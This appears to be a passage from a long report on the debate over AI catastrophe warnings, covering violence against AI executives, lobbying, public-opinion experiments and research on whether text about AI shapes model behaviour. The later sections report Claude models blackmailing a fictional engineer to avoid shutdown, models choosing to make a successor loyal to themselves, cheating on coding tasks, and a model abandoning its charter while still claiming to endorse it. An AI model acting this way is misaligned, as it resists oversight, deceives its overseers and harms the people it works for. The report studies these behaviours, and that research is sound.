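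The number of attacks could also rise quickly, because one attacker can inspire another. If that happens, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. GNET (2026), an academic network that studies extremism online, found people expressing sympathy for Altman's attacker, including one suggestion that "this should be a nightly occurrence". It adds that researchers, who are less visible than chief executives, have also received threats.

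### Talk of inevitable disruption

Executives make many of the most frightening statements about AI. Abrams lists Altman telling senators that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", Elon Musk calling it a fundamental risk to civilisation, and a recent Anthropic post warning of people losing control of AI. She thinks companies must be open about risks but should avoid doomerism and rely on "facts and not fear". That advice is hard to follow when the facts are frightening, as Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction would scare people even if a newspaper reported it soberly.

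Other extremism researchers blame the companies' confidence more than their fear. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports experts' view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. In AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, a researcher says technology executives already make a good case for violence themselves. The article adds that the industry makes matters worse by lobbying against oversight. An executive who says AI will take most office jobs and nobody can stop it gives listeners a grievance and implies that voting won't help. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that hostile posts about AI commonly expressed frustration at corporate and official indifference and concern about the growing concentration of wealth.

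This explanation has the same weakness as Abrams's. It rests on posts, interviews and analogies, and nobody has compared people who heard the confident predictions with similar people who didn't. But unlike the catastrophe argument, it fits the Indianapolis shooting. If it is right, much of the anger would remain even if safety campaigners kept quiet. Lubrano has also warned that silencing reasonable concerns could push more people towards violence (AlterNet), so suppression might increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

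The catastrophe argument does not meet the *Brandenburg* standard for incitement. Critics often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, in which he wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not asking readers to attack anything, though a careless reader could miss the difference. The document police found on Moreno-Gama comes much closer to meeting the standard, because its author asked others to kill and told them where to find the victims.

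Killing a few people would not prevent an AI catastrophe, even if a believer might still reason that it is justified to save everyone. OpenAI would replace a murdered chief executive within days, its competitors would carry on, and the murder would discredit the people asking for a treaty. Campaigners can say this whenever they warn about AI, and it should persuade most people tempted by violence, though perhaps not someone who is severely ill.

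### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of OpenAI's harshest critics, but as a co-founder of the company he was in a position to know.

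Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that campaigners "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent" by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful. His evidence comes from the early history of three companies.

DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of the company's founders at an event the institute held. Another important early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was a major funder of work on AI risk. The founders got money and introductions through these connections, but they already wanted to build AGI. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had worked on the problem since about 2000 and had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

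The warnings played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever both signed an open letter on AI safety connected with a January 2015 Future of Life Institute conference, and by the end of the year both were co-founders of OpenAI. Altman accepted that AI was dangerous and concluded that he should build it. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", someone other than Google should do it first.

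OpenAI also received money because of concern about AI risk. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to it, mainly in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. OpenAI says it raised roughly $135 million in donations as a non-profit, so the grant was more than a fifth of those donations. It was much smaller than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

Anthropic is the clearest case, because it would almost certainly not exist without the warnings. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found it, citing concerns about safety. Tallinn led its first large funding round. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to the same causes, then invested $500 million. Landau-Taylor adds that leaders of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers, invited AI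 companies to recruit at its conferences starting in 2015. Some people who helped launch the companies have since said they regret it.

He also remembers asking two leading campaigners in 2013 why publicity would help, since it might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that both knew the objection and thought it plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. This account is his recollection of private conversations twelve years earlier, but the objection was certainly familiar at the time.

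The argument that AI would have come anyway starts with work that had nothing to do with fear of extinction. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games. In 2012, Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton used such chips to train an image-recognition network that beat its rivals by a wide margin, and large companies began hiring neural network researchers. In 2017, Google engineers trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google had already built a fluent chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

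But Google had not released its chatbot to the public, and it hurried to catch up once ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI had also bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals on making language models larger. Safety researchers helped make these models useful. In 2017, Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues including Legg developed a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which OpenAI later used to turn a text predictor into a cooperative assistant. The warnings probably brought today's systems forward by several months to a few years. An acceleration of decades seems unlikely, given the chips, the transformer and Google's money.

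Speeding up AI is harmful only if AI is dangerous or if people need time to adapt to it. Someone who expects AI mainly to cure diseases should count any speed-up Yudkowsky caused as a benefit. The objection is therefore strongest if the warnings are true, and critics who think them absurd have the least reason to raise it. Even people who believe the warnings have to weigh the lost time against what the warnings achieved. Suppose the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by three years, and each year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing those years would then raise the chance of catastrophe by three points. But the warnings also created most of the field of safety research. Without them, few people would have spent the three extra years on it, so those years would have reduced the risk by much less.

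Landau-Taylor doubts that delaying AI is useful at all. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a less competent government might have to handle AI if it arrives later. This would be a strong objection if campaigners mainly wanted to wait for better politicians, but most of them want time for technical work on alignment, which can accumulate even while governments decline.

He also predicts that warning governments will go as badly as warning entrepreneurs did. He expects officials to develop AI for the military if they conclude that it is too powerful to leave to private companies. He may be partly right, because a listener can accept that AI will be enormously powerful and ignore the warning that nobody will control it. Altman's email shows a milder version of this reaction. But officials can want faster AI without any warning about extinction. Trump wants to stay ahead of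 China although he calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

Another warning today is also likely to have less effect than one did in 2010. Few investors had then considered that AGI might be possible, so hearing it from Yudkowsky was news. Now companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and advertise its power daily. Investors would learn almost nothing new about the potential profits from another essay on superintelligence, though voters may learn something new about the danger.

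### Marketing and favourable regulation

Critics accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction either to impress investors, as Marcus complains, or to win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, made the second accusation in 2023, saying that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

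Altman has talked less about extinction as OpenAI has raised more money, the opposite of what one would expect if such talk sold AI well. He called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015 and signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published in June 2025 while OpenAI was raising record sums, is mostly about abundance. Jensen Huang, whose company profits from nearly all spending on AI, dismisses the predictions of extinction, while Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat them and have no model to sell.

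Anthropic is the exception, since it has kept warning of catastrophe and has become, according to Ellis and colleagues, the most valuable AI start-up in the world. Its reputation for caution may well attract customers and staff. But customers probably don't buy its products because they fear extinction. A bank choosing a chatbot, for example, wants it to be reliable. Investors can also learn how capable a model is by testing it. No study has separated the effect of the warnings on investment from the effect of the products.

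Lobbying is easier to check, because companies have to take positions on particular proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency, 2023 | Require a licence for the most capable models | Altman proposed it to the Senate, but in 2025 called government approval before release "disastrous" |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Require safety plans for models costing over $100 million to train, with possible liability for catastrophes | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill |
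| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing most rules on AI | Several of the largest technology companies lobbied for it. Anthropic's chief executive opposed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it |

The governor of California vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against such laws.

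OpenAI's record doesn't fit a plan to win burdensome rules. It asked for regulation in general but opposed most of the specific versions. In 2022, months before Altman's appeal to the Senate, the company pressed European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk. It is still reasonable to suspect that the warnings served OpenAI by making it look responsible while it lobbied to avoid rules. But that would be the opposite of regulatory capture, and the remedy would be to hold the company to what it said.

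Anthropic fits the charge better, because it supports binding rules. It already published safety plans, so SB 53 required little new work from it and may have required more from Meta. It also favours limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But both Californian bills applied only to developers of very expensive models, and SB 53 places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is the opposite of what a company trying to crush small rivals would want. Both sides also fund political campaigns. Leading the Future, a group that opposes most state regulation, started in 2025 with over $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards.

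The joint request for a slowdown in September 2026 is harder to interpret. If every company stopped at once, the leaders would keep their lead, much as cartel members protect their positions by agreeing to limit production. But they would also have to keep paying for data centres built in expectation of rapid growth. Legislators could make a pause less attractive as a cartel by having a public body set its terms.

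Financial interest can explain the other side's opinions just as easily. Investors who call the warnings a strategy for regulatory capture own shares in companies that regulation would burden, and Meta would have had to comply with both California bills. If financial interest discredits Anthropic's case for SB 53, it also discredits Meta's case against the bill. A rule can be worth having even when it suits a company that supports it, so it is more useful to ask what the rule would require, of whom, and whether it would reduce the risk.

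### The case for amplifying warnings

People who want louder warnings argue that silence leaves decisions about AI to those with the most to gain. They say the public can't consent to a risk it hasn't heard of, and legislators can't ask for safety plans if nobody tells them what the plans should prevent. In a June 2025 essay, Soares urged people who worry about AI to say what they actually believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. In his experience, officials respond better to someone who states an alarming view with confidence than to someone who seems embarrassed by it.

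The results of the British campaign group ControlAI offer some support. It briefed more than 70 parliamentarians and members of the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025, and said that about one in three later backed its campaign. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than their colleagues, and signing a statement takes little effort. But the campaign did reach lawmakers, many of whom had not heard the argument from anyone else.

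The best way to trace a policy to the warnings is to look in its text for the specific dangers they describe, since worries about fraud or privacy would not have put those there. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety backed. The centre had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also names loss of control as one of four major risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess.

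Both documents mostly require companies to plan, test and report. Neither stops anyone from building superintelligence, so an advocate who thinks the danger is near would call them far too weak. They are evidence that the warnings changed the law, but not yet that the warnings made anyone safer.

Company promises have proved less durable. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It applied stricter protections under that policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, arguing that stopping while others continued might not make the world safer. By July, as Abrams notes, it was calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Fear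 of competitors had helped to create the company and then weakened its main promise, which supports the advocates' claim that voluntary action isn't enough.

Coxon's resignation very probably affected the timing of the industry's September request for a slowdown, which the president refused. A vivid warning from an insider can evidently prompt executives to act within days, but it can't make a government willing to act.

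These points support stating the warnings openly more than exaggerating them beyond the evidence. Soares asked people to say what they believe, not more. Exaggeration makes honest warnings less credible, though some campaigners may feel that a little is justified because people tend to ignore dangers they have never seen. Suppose an official hears a stranger put the risk at 30%, and thinks the stranger is equally likely to believe that figure or to be a campaigner who believes 10% and exaggerates. She should take the warning as evidence of a risk of about 20%, which is ten points above the campaigner's real estimate but ten points below that of someone who honestly believes 30%. As more campaigners exaggerate, she will discount every warning further, including those from people who have seen the danger for themselves.

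## Experiments on whether AI catastrophe arguments distract people, demoralise them or mislead AI models

Researchers can test for some of the harms that critics attribute to AI catastrophe arguments, because these harms would appear in ordinary people after ordinary exposure to the arguments. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does, or leaves them too demoralised to act. A newer objection is that AI models, which learn from internet text, might learn to misbehave from predictions that they will.

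### Distraction from present harms

The complaint about distraction became common in 2023, after Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed the statement on extinction. In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, reproduces two of its complaints, that doomsday talk encouraged nations to compete over AI and that it let executives and technologists dominate a discussion that left other communities out. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also said exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, although its committee accepted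 that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

The complaint is right only if talk of extinction causes something that takes effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several proposed explanations of how this happens and finds gaps in each. A simpler explanation for the investment that critics attribute to the warnings, for instance, is that ChatGPT attracted it and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

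Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of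 causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The *P*-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if every one was false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by luck. The *P*-values in the table are adjusted for that.

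| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
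| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction talk distracted people, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. It fell on only one measure, in Study 2, and Study 3 did not replicate that result. Study 3's unadjusted *P*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so any fall among its participants was small. But the two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Two differences in design might explain this. Half of Study 2's participants were British, while Study 3's were American, and each person in Study 2 rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

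The researchers don't seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. An earlier experiment by Daniel Friedrich also found that people who first read about AI safety gave more support to work on present harms, according to Häggström (2024) in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

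### Attention in legislatures and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee, for example, has limited time for hearings, even if its members can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once. The experiments also measured people's answers after a few headlines, whereas weekly front-page coverage of extinction may gradually change which issues readers hear about at all.

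Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to the warnings, describes two possibilities. If the attention available for AI's problems is fixed, more for extinction means less for everything else. But the warnings may also attract new attention to AI, some of which spills over to present harms. Suppose that extinction goes from none of the coverage of AI's dangers to a share *e*, while total coverage grows by a fraction *g*. Coverage of present harms then increases only if

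*g* > *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

If extinction takes 30% of the coverage, the total has to grow by more than 43% for present harms to gain.

Häggström cites Erich Grunewald, who checked what happened to attention and funding for work on AI's present harms after interest in extinction surged in the spring of 2023. Both seem to have risen. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced they would spend over $200 million on AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers.

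The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable, but ministers still spent most of the roundtables on risk discussing catastrophe.

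ChatGPT and its successors had increased interest in everything to do with AI, so none of these figures shows how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. Grunewald's analysis of Google searches tried to account for this. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright. A better test would compare legislatures that campaigners had briefed about extinction with similar ones they had not, looking at hearings and bills on present harms in each.

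The evidence therefore counts against the claim that warnings make the public forget present harms, but only weakly against the claim that they draw institutions' attention away from those harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, and her data support little more than that.

### Despair

Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that writers on technological risk ignore the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom". He asked why anyone would give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink nuclear weapons if humanity is finished anyway. He cited a 2013 survey in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. He wrote that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the future looked so grim that "we have to focus on looking after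 ourselves and those we love".

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reported that 54% of the survey's respondents put the risk of our way of life ending within 100 years at 50% or more. The survey also asked about three responses to this prospect, and Pinker quoted only the bleakest. According to the University of Wollongong's *The far future is rapidly drawing closer*, about half of all respondents agreed with the statement about looking after ourselves, while almost 80% agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life". More than a third said the world faced a final conflict between good and evil.

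The first two percentages add up to nearly 130%, so close to 30% of respondents, or about three-fifths of those who agreed with the bleak statement, must have agreed with both. For these respondents, agreeing that people should look after their families evidently didn't mean giving up on changing the world.

Pinker's figure also lacks a comparison. About half of everyone surveyed agreed with the statement, so a majority among the pessimists doesn't show that pessimism made much difference. Even if pessimists agreed far more often than optimists, pessimism might not be the cause, since people who already feel helpless may be more likely to believe that civilisation will collapse. The survey also covered threats to humanity in general, and it couldn't show the effect of hearing a warning because nobody was given one.

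Elsewhere, Pinker wrote that people's emotions are "irrelevant if the risks are real". They are irrelevant to whether people should believe the warnings, but fatalism is more dangerous if the risks are real, because people who might have prevented a disaster do nothing. Campaigners therefore have as much reason as sceptics to take the objection about despair seriously.

A newer study suggests that whether people despair about the end of the world depends on what they think will cause it. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw global threats as more serious and supported more extreme action against them. People who believed divine forces controlled the apocalypse were less inclined to do so. Humans would cause an AI catastrophe, so this counts against Pinker's prediction,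 although it is again a correlation. The contrast between the two groups suggests that telling people nobody can stop AI would discourage them more than telling them it is dangerous. Support for extreme action is not entirely reassuring, though, given the fear that warnings provoke violence.

Campaigners have found that many people don't respond to warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, concluded that such messages had not produced sustained public pressure. They argue that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth accelerates, and can't connect the scenario to their own lives. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern more. This is a reason to choose other messages, but people who ignore a warning haven't been demoralised by it.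 The report also came out ten months before Coxon's resignation, which reached a far larger audience.

Hoes and Gilardi also recorded participants' feelings towards AI and whether they would sign a petition for its responsible development, but the published article focuses mainly on participants' estimates of risk. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the extinction headlines made people gloomier or less willing to sign. That would only show the effect of reading five headlines once, whereas Pinker's claim is about years of repetition. To test his claim, researchers would have to send some people regular warnings over many months, send others different news, and then count letters to politicians, donations and votes.

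### How text about AI could shape AI

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document and write in many different voices. In later stages, together called post-training, developers reward it for solving problems and for answering as a helpful assistant.

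When a developer tells a pretrained model that it is an AI assistant, the model's prediction of what the assistant does next depends partly on the text about AI in its training data. If most of the stories in that text resemble *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills the crew, the model may predict that an AI character will deceive and murder. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on such text makes models more likely to misbehave. Some could object to warnings about AI for this reason even if the warnings were true. The objection would then be more serious, because a model's bad habits could cause a catastrophe only if the technology were dangerous.

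Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that began with pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns, on about 550 billion tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. There were four versions:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
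- The filtered model read the same collection after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL. The list removed about 9% of documents.
- The "misalignment" model read the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs chose to do wrong.
- The "alignment" model read the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs faced similar choices and did right.

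The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text and were written as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The team then asked each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage from the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

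| Model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, including on the textbook questions. The effect of text about badly behaved AI was much smaller and didn't extend to those questions. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the "misalignment" model's 51% means it had no clear preference, not that it had become malicious. The team also wrote an average of about 2,800 documents for each matching question, far more than any campaigner is likely to publish about a single situation.

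The filtered model is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, since it did much better than the unfiltered one on both sets. But the blocklist removed almost everything about AI, from film villains to product announcements, so the 14-point difference on the matching questions can't show how much damage catastrophe arguments do.

Post-training reduced the differences without eliminating them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose badly 34% of the time and the "alignment" model 9%, which narrowed the gap from 36 percentage points to 25. The "misalignment" model now behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

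### Larger models and harder tests

Choosing between two written options is very different from using a computer unsupervised. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test in March 2026 on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 systems. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI and another on the same number about bad AI, and gave a third copy none. They then trained all three copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effects.

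On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In most conversation tests, the models trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the untouched model. Compared with the model trained on bad examples, the one trained on good examples was less willing to blackmail someone but showed less concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models carried out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

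OpenAI suggested that 340 million tokens of these documents may have been too few. That is possible for a larger model, but Tice and colleagues had got most of their benefit from about 500 million tokens added late in training. OpenAI's results suggest that training data about misbehaving AI makes little difference once a model has had extensive training on reasoning.

Anthropic's experience was more favourable to the hypothesis. In 2025 the company found that its Claude models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations,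 so it had little guidance for using software tools by itself. They think it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave. In a related sabotage test, it behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

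This shows that good text can help, but Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without the evil-AI text to see whether it would still resort to blackmail. They also suspect science fiction more than essays about risk. The company was therefore more confident in its public statement than the experiments justify.

The later training may explain why the two companies got different results. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems unrelated to ethics. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar pattern in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a shipping business in which a model had to choose a crew, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest. They trained models on millions of words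 about charter-following dispatchers, then on 8,192 examples where both approaches gave the same answer.

When the two approaches later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. But if just 164 of the practice examples had favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked about its values. The experiment did not involve evil AI, but it suggests that a little contrary training can outweigh a lot of reading. If so, developers could counteract the effects of warnings with little training, but rewards for winning or cheating could undo the effects of stories about good AI just as easily.

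Geodesic Research, the Cambridge organisation where Tice's team works, now says adding good examples is "not a one-size-fits-all solution", and thinks long reinforcement learning may be the most important source of misalignment. These experiments also can't settle what happens with much more capable systems. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's worry that the problem could get much worse when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written far more negatively about superhuman AI than about chatbots.

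### Silence, filtering and better examples

In *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that people should stop writing about dangerous AI because of the harm such text might do. They argue that a plan for safe AI that "requires that no one on the internet critique the plan" is a bad plan, because somebody always will. They blame the company that designed a model if it becomes dangerous when people express concern about it. They add that any AI intelligent enough to be a threat could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once switched off.

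The last point answers only part of the objection, because self-fulfilling misalignment is about a model's inclinations, and a model may know that resources are useful without being inclined to seize them. Blaming the company doesn't remove the harm either, if companies do build such fragile systems. But their main argument holds, because if a single critic can corrupt a system, critics' silence could not protect anyone from it.

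*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, argues that one more story makes a negligible difference among so many. The results from Tice's team allow a rough estimate of that difference. Adding 5.5 billion tokens about bad AI raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on the matching questions. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, a 1,500-token essay would raise them by less than two millionths of a percentage point, and ten thousand reprints by less than two hundredths. The effect may not be proportional, and a document that describes a particular model by name may matter more. The group also argued that models mostly behave as post-training teaches them rather than like characters from fiction. Anthropic's later findings weaken that argument for situations that post-training doesn't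 cover.

Silence would also require novelists and film studios to cooperate, as well as safety researchers, and everything already published would remain online. A developer can remove text from its own training data without asking anyone to stop writing, so readers lose nothing. Filtering lowered the scores of Tice's models on tests of general ability by about one percentage point on average, while adding good examples lowered them by two to four points.

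Filtering has other drawbacks. A reader discussing *Alignment Pretraining* online guessed that filtering would make models better behaved at first but have several indirect bad effects. A model that had never read about AI risk would also be poor at helping people understand the subject or helping researchers reduce the danger. Filtering did much less good than adding examples of AIs that behave well. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so a developer could hardly write them without explaining the danger.

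Another approach keeps the text but labels it. Young describes an experiment at Geodesic in which researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in a special mode, signalled by a marker, but behave well otherwise. The aim is to confine bad behaviour to that mode, which developers can then avoid using.

Sceptics' articles should get the same scrutiny. If stories of good AI make models behave better, an essay predicting that AI will value humanity might help slightly, whether or not its prediction is sound. But the documents in the experiments showed an AI choosing well in a dangerous situation, and an article dismissing the danger as imaginary contains no such example.

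The case for filtering training data is stronger for technical details than for arguments. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it infer when someone is watching. Like a dangerous recipe, such an account is an information hazard, but here the model is the reader who might misuse it. A company can leave these details out of the training data without stopping public debate about whether the model is safe.

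## Attempts to discourage AI warnings and their critics

Companies and politicians have pressured people who warn about AI catastrophe, and critics of the warnings have complained of pressure too. The people applying this pressure rarely say that an idea is true but too harmful to spread. More often they question the speakers' motives, accuse them of breaking a rule, or worry about losing money.

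### The campaign of September 2026

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X attacking AI safety groups. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, each of which became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary.

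The claim about liability laws is an ordinary policy argument that supporters of regulation can answer. But whether effective altruists are a cult has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

Johnston found that many of the accounts promoting these attacks had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry political groups such as Leading the Future. He also found many posts by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype. Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

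The timing of the attacks is weak evidence that they were planned. A thread with 173 million views by late September would have provoked critics without any plan, and Coxon's allies would have shared it without one too. Payments or shared instructions would be much better evidence of a plan on either side.

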